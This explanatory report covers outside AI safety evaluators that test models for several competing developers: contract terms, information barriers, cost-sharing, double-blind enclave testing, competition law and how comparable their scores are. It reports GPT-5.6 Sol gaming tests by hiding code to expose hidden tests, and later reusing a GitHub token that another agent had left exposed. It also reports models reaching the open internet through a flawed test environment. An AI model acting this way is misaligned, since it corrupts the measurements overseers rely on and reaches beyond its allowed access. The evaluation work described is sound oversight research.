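# Safety evaluators that work for several AI developers: comparable results, shared standards and concentration

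## Who tests frontier AI models, and what a non-exclusive contract is

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the best current performance. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and have also let outsiders do some of the testing. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. Only a handful of evaluators work with frontier developers, and most of those serve several competing developers under contracts that leave them free to do so.

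The practice is recent. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, keeps a public list of its model evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The earliest entry, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, dates from March 2023, and by September 2026 the list had fifteen entries.

### One engagement, from scope to release

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR's summary (2026) shows most of what happens in such an engagement, including a part that went badly.

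The first step is to decide which questions the test should answer. Here, they were whether the model could carry out AI research with no human help, and whether it had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook on dangerous abilities. METR focused more on what the model can do than on whether its aims match its makers' intentions, because METR thinks ability is still the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control. Evaluators usually use their own methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this kind of work as open-ended testing, in which the outside team arrives at its own claim about a particular ability.

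A careful evaluator does much of the work before it sees the model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote before taking its present name in February 2025, describes a preregistration routine in which staff write and approve the experiments in advance, along with a draft of the report. The plan covers the tasks, the baselines for comparison, the scoring and the kind of headline statement to expect. Staff leave the final prompts open because they can tune them only once they have the model. The institute prepares this way because time is limited. It allows one to two weeks for a light round of automated tests with quality checks and reporting, and several weeks for the deepest tier, in which specialists probe the model by hand.

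Then comes access. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is one saved version of a model during its development) and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safety restrictions. Both came through an API, an interface over which METR sends requests and receives answers, so the model itself stayed with OpenAI. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. OpenAI added a set-up guide to its Codex harness, a harness being the software that gives a model its task and tools and records what it does, and updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. That is generous by the standards of the field. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that most evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has. (Five of that paper's 48 authors work at METR or at Apollo Research, another evaluator,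 so it is partly a view from inside the trade.)

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, a set of software tasks rated by how long a skilled person needs to complete each one. The suite measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had run on the same harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

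The estimate of the model's time horizon varied by a factor of more than twenty depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheats as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, too wide to be useful. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold, but it based that conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

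OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before it was published. METR says there was an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

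The developer decides whether to release a model. OpenAI considers outside results alongside its own tests and publishes summaries of them in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany a launch. Outside results sometimes lead to changes. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American government institutes with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. They also report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for testing, and often only days, which limits how much they can find.

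### Evaluation, audit and consultancy

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol was an evaluation because it measured a model. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. They use "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, and "assessment" to cover both evaluation and verification. Consultancy means advising the company on what to fix.

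METR's review of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 is close to an audit. Anthropic wrote the report's argument about risk and gave METR an unredacted version, and METR published its opinion of the document (METR, 2026). Brundage and colleagues place an earlier METR review of this kind among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels, but they hold that frontier AI auditing in their full sense does not exist yet.

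Consultancy overlaps with both. For the release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user trained it further. Few outside organisations have the infrastructure to repeat those experiments, so OpenAI asked outsiders, including METR, to critique its method. OpenAI adopted some of the changes they recommended and explained why it rejected others. The reviewers were therefore both checking the company's evidence and advising it on how to improve that evidence.

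The distinction between advising and auditing matters because an adviser that later audits the same company ends up assessing its own work. Arthur Andersen did this at the energy company Enron, and Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to keep the two roles strictly separate. The field has not yet done so. METR measures models and reviews risk reports, and according to METR's *Featured Research* it has also advised developers on their safety policies, the documents in which a company commits to particular tests and safeguards. With so few specialists, it is hard to see how the roles could have stayed separate.

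### The evaluators in late 2026

Besides METR, the private evaluators mentioned most often are Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio. The main public ones are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The private evaluators have quite different sources of income.

METR does not take payment from developers. It states that it "does not accept compensation for any of this work", and its About page adds that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. It does use a large amount of free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, says that some decline it, and lists API credits as one form it can take. Free usage of this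 kind involves no cash but has value, and OpenAI counts it as compensation while METR does not count it as funding.

Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market rate that never depends on the result, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Under the same norms, it refuses grants and investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Irregular, a start-up, raised $80 million in September 2025 in a round led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint, the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported in August 2026.

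| Evaluator | Legal form | Subject | Developers it has worked with | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | What AI agents can do unaided, and the risk of losing control of them | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon | Donations; a small contract with the European AI Office | METR |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Deception by models | OpenAI | Fees from clients | Apollo Research; Globes |
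| Irregular | Start-up company | Cyberattack skills | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta | Venture capital | Globes |
| SecureBio | Private organisation | Biological risk | OpenAI | – | Brundage and colleagues; OpenAI |
| UK AISI | Government institute | Chemical, biological and cyber misuse; autonomy; safeguards; effects on society | OpenAI, Anthropic | Public funds, about £66 million a year | Brundage and colleagues; AI Security Institute |
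| US CAISI | Government agency | Safety and security tests before release | OpenAI, Anthropic | Public funds; substantially fewer resources than UK AISI | Brundage and colleagues |

The column of developers may be incomplete because developers do not always name their testers. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessment without identifying who did it. Apollo Research's legal form is also slightly uncertain. Brundage and colleagues counted it among the non-profits in January 2026, while Globes called it a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) in August.

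In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the whole field probably had only a few hundred full-time employees working specifically on frontier AI. Their figures were roughly 21 to 50 staff at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo Research and more than 100 technical staff at UK AISI. Globes reports about 35 at Irregular, which brings the total for the four to around 170 to 205. That excludes SecureBio, CAISI and smaller groups, so the estimate looks about right for its date. It may already be too low, because METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026, much of which will presumably be spent on staff.

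### Why the contracts leave evaluators free

A non-exclusive contract lets an evaluator work for anyone, paid or unpaid, but the evaluator must keep secret what it learns from each client. An exclusive contract would bar it from working for the client's competitors, perhaps for a fixed period or in one subject such as biological risk.

There is little direct evidence about the contracts, because developers negotiate them individually and keep the terms confidential. The excerpts OpenAI has published forbid an assessor from using confidential information for anything except its work for OpenAI, and they require approval before publication. They contain no clause against working for a rival, but they are only excerpts, and what evaluators do in practice is better evidence. Of the fifteen entries on METR's list, twelve were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, and two of those covered models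 from both companies in a single report. The other three concerned the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested with no company involved. The clearest case is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, a single exercise that gave METR access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

A shortage of evaluators probably explains most of this. If only a few people can test a model for, say, virology skills, one developer's exclusive contract leaves its competitors with nobody to test their models. Evaluators also spend months building tasks and collecting human baselines, and it makes little sense to use them on only one company's models. UK AISI compares new systems with people and with other leading models, and it could not make the second comparison if it tested only one developer's models.

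An evaluator with a single client depends on that client for everything, so outsiders would have little reason to trust it more than an internal test team. Brundage and colleagues add that someone who has seen inside several companies can spot patterns, pass on good practice and compare developers directly. Exclusivity would also be odd for a public institute or a charity that exists to inform the public.

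Developers have a reason to want an exclusive contract, because a non-exclusive evaluator may handle a company's unreleased model in the same month as a competitor's. The usual safeguard is an information barrier, meaning rules and separate teams that keep one client's secrets from reaching another. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal code name and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see its output. Developers that share an evaluator also share its time, and one in a hurry cannot use an exclusive contract to get tested sooner. Evaluators cannot take every job, and Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators choose partly by how risky a system seems and partly by how much they expect to learn from testing it.

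Once the same few organisations test competing models, buyers and governments will want to compare the results. They can do this only if the results are comparable, meaning that a difference between two results reflects the models and not how the evaluator tested them. The three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a result can depend on a single scoring rule. A method used on every developer's models may also become a standard, so it matters who wrote it and who can correct it. Concentration means that a shared evaluator's mistake can affect everyone who relies on it. According to Irregular's own account, as reported by Globes, one fault in its test environment led to incidents in 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached the open internet.

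## What an evaluator may carry from one client to the next

Reusing tests is the main benefit of serving several developers, but how far an evaluator can do so depends on its contracts. Some contract terms protect only the client's secrets and don't restrict the evaluator's tools. Others also cover tasks, code and know-how that the evaluator produced while working for the client.

### What sharing saves

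Let F be the fixed cost of building a test suite, including what the evaluator pays skilled people to attempt the tasks as a human baseline. Each model then adds a smaller cost, m, for computing, staff time and the report. If N developers each bring one model and split the fixed cost equally, each of them pays

F/N + m

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $2 million and m is $0.2 million. A single client would pay $2.2 million, two clients $1.2 million each, and five clients $0.6 million each. Together, the five would pay $3 million, compared with $11 million if each hired a separate evaluator that built its own suite. Adding a second client cuts the price per client by $1 million, but adding a fifth cuts it by only $0.1 million, so the economic case for sharing an evaluator mostly supports having a few clients rather than all of them.

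Real costs are hard to find. The nearest thing is an estimate in AI Lab Watch's blog post *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators*, written when Claude 3 Opus was a current model, that about 10,000 hours of work went into an evaluator's test suites. At an assumed $200 an hour, including overheads, that comes to $2 million, or $1 million at $100 an hour. The hours are one blogger's rough estimate, and F has probably risen since, because a test of what models can do over many hours needs people who will spend many hours on each baseline.

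The formula also leaves out some costs. AI Lab Watch quotes Anthropic as saying that its work with METR required significant science and engineering support from Anthropic. Each developer has to provide all of that support itself, however many others use the same evaluator. Evaluators also pay F more than once, because they have to write new tasks when old ones leak or become too easy.

Contract terms can affect the cost per client more than the number of clients does. If the evaluator may reuse only a share s of its work and must redo the rest for each client, that cost becomes sF/N + (1 − s)F + m. If s is one half, five clients pay $1.4 million each instead of $0.6 million, and adding more clients could never bring the cost below $1.2 million.

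Developers have also already paid the fixed cost of building their own test suites. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes that developers submit their internal tests to outside organisations, which would keep the tests private but run them on a wider range of models. The developer that owns each test would have to give permission, and its competitors would have to accept scores from a rival's test.

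### Who owns what an engagement produces

The full contracts are confidential, so the best evidence on ownership is the excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025. OpenAI calls them illustrative, and they may come from different contracts. The table below combines a reading of those excerpts with what METR and SecureBio have published about their own practice, so other developers' contracts may differ.

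| What the engagement uses or produces | Usual owner | Use for a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | The evaluator, if it wrote them beforehand; possibly the client, if the evaluator wrote them on the job | Free for earlier tasks; doubtful without permission for the others |
| Human baselines | The evaluator | Free, unless a client commissioned them |
| Harness code | The evaluator | Free for the general code; not for changes that reveal something about a client's model |
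| Staff skill | The staff themselves | Free for general skill; not for techniques that depend on a client's secrets |
| Model outputs | The client controls them | Barred while that version of the model is unreleased |
| Findings | The evaluator writes them; the client controls any confidential content | Free once published |

A task suite that the evaluator finished before signing the contract is fairly safe to reuse with other clients, because the excerpts exempt information that the evaluator can show it already rightfully possessed. The evaluator bears the burden of proof, so it has reason to keep dated copies of its tasks.

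The evaluator has less freedom to reuse tasks that it writes during the engagement. The excerpts list "Supplier Work Product" as confidential information, which the evaluator may use only to perform services for OpenAI. Another clause lets the evaluator use its work product for non-commercial research, publication and education. That clause applies whether the evaluator keeps this right or OpenAI licenses it back, which suggests that OpenAI owns the work under some contracts. A paid test for Anthropic would hardly count as non-commercial. METR, which takes no money from developers, could argue that its tests for a competitor are research, but Apollo Research, which charges a market rate, would have a much harder time arguing this. The excerpts do not define work product, however, so the full contracts could allow less reuse or more.

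Human baselines are the easiest to reuse, since they record how people did on a task and contain nothing about any client's model. Harness code is mostly reusable too. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its agents (the software that lets a model act on a task) are public, and its core staff can read the code that analyses results. For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of both that only the people on that evaluation can open. A change to the secret copy might be an ordinary bug fix or might reveal how an unreleased model calls its tools, so someone has to decide which it is before the change goes back into the common code.

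Skill is the hardest to classify. A researcher who spends three weeks on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, learns which prompts and tools work. She will bring that knowledge to her next client whether she means to or not. The excerpts treat work product "created or discovered" through an unreleased model as confidential, which is broad enough to cover a prompting trick. Nobody could enforce that strictly. A workable rule would let evaluators reuse general lessons, such as checking transcripts for cheating, but not anything that reveals how a particular unreleased model behaves.

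Outputs become easier to use after a release, but not for every version an evaluator has tested. The excerpts define a non-public model as one that OpenAI has not released by the evaluator's planned publication date, and they apply this definition to individual versions and snapshots. Evaluators often test early checkpoints, or versions without the usual safeguards, that are never released. Under that wording, the outputs of such a version stay confidential even when customers are using the finished model.

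### The contract terms

Confidentiality clauses are the broadest restriction on what an evaluator may share between clients. The clauses in OpenAI's excerpts cover its business, finances, products, customers and programming techniques, as well as the terms of the contract itself. An evaluator therefore cannot show Google what OpenAI agreed to, which makes it harder for the field to agree on common terms. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement.

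One excerpt ends the duty of confidence two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. It also exempts anything the evaluator develops independently, but only if the people who developed it had no access to OpenAI's proprietary information. That condition is hard for a team of twenty to meet, because the specialists who would write the next deception test are probably the ones who ran the last one on an unreleased OpenAI model. The clause therefore favours larger evaluators, which can keep a separate group of test writers away from client work.

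Once a finding is public, the evaluator can use it anywhere, so a client whose approval is required before publication also controls what the evaluator can take to its next client. OpenAI reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR (2025) had to submit its review of the gpt-oss experiments, which contained 17 recommendations, for OpenAI's approval under a non-disclosure agreement. Sato, answering for METR on the forum LessWrong, listed what was cut from METR's report on GPT-5: further details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. They did remove some raw material that other evaluators could have learned from.

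SecureBio states a firmer position. It lets developers point out confidential business information but not redact results to hide performance or unfavourable findings, and it tells readers whether a redaction materially affects the conclusions. These practices expand on AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote together. It is unclear how they fit with the terms in OpenAI's excerpts, which require OpenAI's written approval for any publication. SecureBio has assessed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it either negotiated different terms or relies on OpenAI to use its veto sparingly.

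Some things should stay unpublished even when the client does not object. In a paper that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for being as open as possible about methods. But it would withhold dangerous datasets and insights into jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), to prevent misuse and to keep the tests out of training data.

Training on test material does more harm when several developers share the tests. If one client trains on the tasks, its score becomes meaningless and comparisons with its competitors become misleading. If the tasks then leak further, the evaluator has to pay F again. SecureBio forbids developers to train on any part of its evaluations. It also withholds answers and scoring information, and reports only overall statistics so that a developer cannot optimise for particular tasks. It adds canary strings (distinctive text that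 makes a leaked file easier to find). It keeps a holdout set, which it shares with no outside organisation, and regularly compares each model's results on that set with its results on the other tasks. A model that does much better on the tasks that have circulated has probably seen them. However, a developer that receives only an overall score has little chance to spot a grading error or learn which weakness to fix.

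Each side also has to trust the other with the data it keeps. A developer that logs an evaluator's prompts has a copy of the test, which is why OpenAI offers what it calls zero-data retention "where needed". The evaluator holds transcripts of an unreleased model, and OpenAI's published excerpts set no deadline for deleting them. An evaluator has a good reason to keep the transcripts, because it needs them to rescore old runs if it later changes a scoring rule, as it might after the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that made evaluators delete everything at the end of each engagement would protect the client but damage later comparisons.

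Evaluators use information barriers to address clients' worries about this. METR sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation, and marks documents and chat channels accordingly. It shares its own tasks and methods widely in-house, but restricts an unreleased model's capabilities, evaluation timetable and developer's name to the researchers working on the evaluation. Staff use the model's code name even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns against leaks that are easy to overlook, such as revealing names in calendar entries, betting on prediction markets with inside knowledge, or confirming that it does not have access to a model. It keeps a log of slips and near misses. This account is METR's own, though its security controls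 have contributed to an outside certification (SOC 2 Type I).

Barriers between an evaluator's staff do not always stop one client's model from using what another's has left behind. OpenAI (2026) reported that in a cyber test UK AISI ran in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol found and reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible, without any employee passing it on. Evaluators that give agents live internet access will have to remove what one client's model leaves online before they test the next client's.

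The last term concerns hazards that an evaluator may discover at one client and that also threaten another, such as a fault in a shared test environment or a jailbreak that works on several models. OpenAI's excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court requires, but contain no general exception for safety warnings. Without one, the evaluator must get permission or leave out everything that would identify the first client. UK AISI's notice about the July test did something like this. OpenAI learned that its model accounted for two of 19 events and another lab's models for the rest, and its public account doesn't name that lab. OpenAI has since promised clearer notification processes. The simplest fix would be a clause, agreed in advance, that lets the evaluator warn its other clients about a hazard without saying where it found it.

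### Tests whose prompts the developer cannot see

Bans on training and promises not to log prompts still require the evaluator to trust the developer. When an evaluator tests a model through the developer's API, the prompts arrive on the developer's computers as readable text. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model itself, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator readable frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

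A pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 kept both sides' assets hidden. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists the partners as AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing; MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks; the Singapore AI Safety Institute; and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes PySyft, the software the test ran on.

The method depends on a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in working memory with keys that no software can read, including the software of the cloud company that owns the machine. The enclave also produces a signed fingerprint of the programs running on it, so outsiders can check what will happen to their data before they send any. To begin an evaluation, one party rents and starts the enclave, which lets it switch the enclave off but gives it no other privilege. Both parties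 check the fingerprint. The developer then uploads its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads its prompts and test code. Each reviews the other's code, and both must approve before anything runs. The enclave then runs the test and releases the result to the party they chose beforehand.

Code review may expose trade secrets, so Trask and colleagues let each party black out passages, provided the hidden passages call only functions from an approved list. Those functions perform simple operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and cannot send anything over a network. The evaluator does not learn how a hidden passage works, but it knows that the passage cannot transmit the evaluator's prompts.

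The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The prompts came from MLCommons' AILuminate, a safety benchmark with 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. The organisers used a reserve set that no model had processed, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and graded them. In a separate run, the Singapore institute used its own private prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore.

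The parties published the method but no safety score. MINT's research digest, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, relays AVERI's account that it gave Google a confidential report, and reports that AVERI took no payment. The public therefore learned that the arrangement can work, but not how safe the model is. The arrangement still went much further than the trial that Anthropic and UK AISI ran in 2024. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* recounts that the trial used only public material, namely the old model GPT-2 and a few rows of a biology dataset.

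For an evaluator with several clients, the attraction is that one client's test need not spoil the suite for the next. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing cost below 5%, a figure they take from earlier work on the chip, and identify legal agreements and code review as the main burden. Much of that burden falls on every engagement, because each developer's code is different. Suppose that it adds h to the cost per client, and that ordinary testing would expose the suite so much that the evaluator had to replace it after k clients. Hidden-prompt testing is then cheaper if h is less than F/k − F/N. With F at $2 million, a suite that would otherwise last for two clients and five clients to serve, it pays for itself if h is below $0.6 million. (These figures are illustrative too.)

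Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the full design. Removing Google's proprietary components from the code that runs Gemini would have taken too much engineering, so some code was neither inspected nor on the approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build needs private signing keys. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own services also signed and verified the enclave's fingerprint. An evaluator that seriously distrusted Google would therefore get less protection than "double-blind" suggests, though still much more than a promise not to keep logs would give.

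Scale is another obstacle. Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in its family and fitted on one chip, while the largest models would need clusters of enclaves with encrypted links between them. The method also suits some tests better than others. A list of prompts is easy to seal inside the enclave, but a cyber test that gives an agent live internet access conflicts with the basic rule that nothing in the enclave may send data out.

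### The shared evaluator and competition law

Contracts and barriers protect each client from its competitors, while competition law protects the public from competitors learning so much about one another that they stop competing. Rivals can coordinate without meeting if an intermediary they all deal with passes information between them. Lawyers call this "hub and spoke", with the intermediary as the hub. American courts generally look for an understanding among the rivals themselves, beyond their separate deals with the hub. European law can also hold the intermediary liable. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings for makers of plastic additives and supplied them with sales data, although it sold no additives itself.

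An evaluator's ordinary work is far from that, because the evaluator rarely needs to know about prices or customers, the usual subjects of a cartel. But it does learn when a model is due for release, what the model can do and which safeguards the developer plans, and a competitor could use all of this. A developer that knew its main rival was two months from release might hold back its own model. If the evaluator told every client how strict the others meant to be, they might all settle on the weakest safeguards that wouldn't embarrass any of them, which would be bad for safety as well as competition.

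The confidentiality terms and barriers described above are the first safeguard, since an evaluator that tells each client nothing about the others cannot be a hub. Avoiding that role is harder when the evaluator wants to compare clients. In its joint exercise with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, METR dealt with this by separating the reports. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, describes a private report for each company with the details about that company, and one public report that summarised the findings across all four.

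With so few companies, averaging hides individual scores less well than it seems to. If a report gives the mean score of four developers, each can use its own score to work out the mean of the other three. With two developers, each can work out the other's score exactly. An evaluator can avoid this by describing results in words, or by waiting until the models are public. METR is similarly cautious about conversation. Its staff may make specific comparisons that public information supports, but it asks them not to say that no lab is close to some capability, because that would draw on everything they have seen in private.

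Joint meetings also need care. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI said it would bring together national institutes, evaluators and other AI developers to improve how they run dangerous tests. Competition authorities have little reason to object to a discussion of how to isolate a test network. The participants should still have a written agenda and a lawyer present, because they also know when each company plans to release its next model.

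## Whether results from different developers can be compared

Scores that one evaluator gives to different developers' models are only partly comparable, even when the tasks are the same, because they also depend on the conditions of each test and on luck. If the evaluator tests OpenAI's model in June and Anthropic's in July, for example, either factor can contribute to a difference between the two scores. Being able to compare results is still one of the main arguments for sharing an evaluator.

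One can write a score as the sum of four terms:

score = L + E + C + e

L is the model's true level on whatever the test measures. E is the evaluator effect, meaning anything that this evaluator's tasks, graders and habits add to the score or take away from it. C is the effect of the test conditions, such as which version of the model the evaluator had. The last term, e, is chance, since a model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The difference between the scores of models A and B is then

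(L_A − L_B) + (E_A − E_B) + (C_A − C_B) + (e_A − e_B)

Readers want to know the first bracket. Using one evaluator can remove only the second, and it does so only if the evaluator affects both models equally. Suppose its graders are strict and take five points off every model. The difference between A and B stays the same. But if they dislike A's long-winded answers and take five points off A and one off B, two equally good models end up four points apart. (For time horizons, which grow by multiplication, the terms add up on a logarithmic scale, so a bias multiplies the number of hours.)

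### When one evaluator is enough, and when it is not

Irregular's CyScenarioBench, in which a model must carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, is probably the best public example of a shared evaluator producing comparable results. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the scores that several developers report in their own documents. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Claude Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%, while Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the numbers were comparable between developers. Readers have to take Irregular's word for that, but the gap between 29% and zero is wide.

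The two zeros are less informative because Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro may differ a good deal in skill, but the test is too hard to show it. Tests can also be too easy to show differences. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, so a large gap in their ability to exploit software flaws became clear only when harder tests came out.

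Scoring every model by the same rule was not enough to make results comparable in METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR got a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours when it discarded those runs and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The choice of rule would not affect a comparison if all models cheated equally often, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, so the choice changes its score much more than a competitor's.

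Each of the three rules for counting cheating attempts can distort the results. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempt left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR adds that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a small change in wording could change one model's score but not another's.

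The rule can also change how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* placed the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A figure of 270 hours would appear to put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of both, although a fair comparison would also count the Claude models' cheats as successes. The ranking based on 11.3 hours is also tentative, because the interval around that figure is wide.

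Unclear instructions cause a similar problem. In late 2025, CAISI reviewed transcripts of its own tests and found that its rules were inconsistent. On CVE-Bench, a test in which models attack web applications with known weaknesses, CAISI had told models not to look up "any additional information" about the weakness. But it considered downloading the application's source code reasonable, since a human researcher would do the same. A model that obeyed the rule would therefore have lost a legitimate method that a less obedient model could still use. CAISI rewrote the rule to allow the source code and forbid published exploits. It warns that when models differ in how readily they ignore or exploit unclear rules, a test may measure that difference as well as skill.

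### Conditions that vary between tests

Two tests by one evaluator may still use different versions of a model, and versions can differ a lot. UK AISI tested an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one with stronger cyber skills. Epoch AI traces part of the public argument about this model to confusion between an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, and the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected companies in April 2026. People who called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal were often right about the checkpoint they had in mind. Sources can also name the tested model differently. UK AISI writes that it tested GPT-5.5, while The Decoder, a news site, calls the model in UK AISI's chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber".

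Safeguards can make a model look less capable than it is. A released model may refuse to attack a network that it could easily break into, and a refusal usually scores the same as a failure. METR had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions, but not every developer supplies such a version. Comparing one company's unrestricted model with another's restricted model would mostly measure the second company's safeguards. Evaluators should test both models without safeguards to learn what a thief could do with stolen weights, and with safeguards to learn what the public can do.

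Access to a model's reasoning affects what the evaluator can detect. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, where a plan to cheat may be easier to spot than in the finished code. If another developer supplies only summaries, the evaluator may miss some of that model's cheating and count those runs as successes, so the more open company could get the lower score. An evaluator can guard against this by scoring both models only on the kinds of material it has for both, and reporting separately what it learns from the extra access.

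The harness can matter more than any of these, as the ARC Prize results below suggest. It also interacts with the computing budget. UK AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task in its set of short cyber tasks so that it can compare models over time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what models can do. Without it, however, the best models succeed so often that UK AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. Recent models also gain more than older ones from a bigger budget, so raising the limit changes the gaps between models as well as their individual scores. Giving every model the same budget is fair in one sense, but the resulting comparison holds only for that budget.

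The number of attempts is part of the budget too. Some published scores give the chance of success on one attempt, and others count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Epoch AI found that UK AISI's figures use one attempt, while OpenAI reports success within 12 attempts on its hacking puzzles and within 16 on its simulated networks. If a model has a 10% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%, in 12 attempts and about 81% in 16. The same model could therefore score 10% in one report and 81% in another, even if neither evaluator made an error.

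A time limit within a task favours models that respond quickly. The time an evaluator has for the whole engagement affects elicitation, because staff who spend a month with one model will find better prompts and tools than staff who get three days with its competitor. In its early lessons, the AI Security Institute asked how much effort to spend tailoring a test to each model, and how this affects comparisons. Identical prompts avoid favouritism but may happen to suit one model. Equal effort on each model is probably fairer, though it is harder to define, and outsiders can check it only if the evaluator keeps records.

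Leaked test material raises the scores of only the models that have seen it. A model may see it during training, or during the test if it can search the internet. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not recommend either setting, and CAISI discovered the difference only by reading transcripts that the other evaluators had posted. It now runs its coding tests offline. In cyber tests, it lets models install software and visit a list of approved sites, because looking things up is a normal part of that work.

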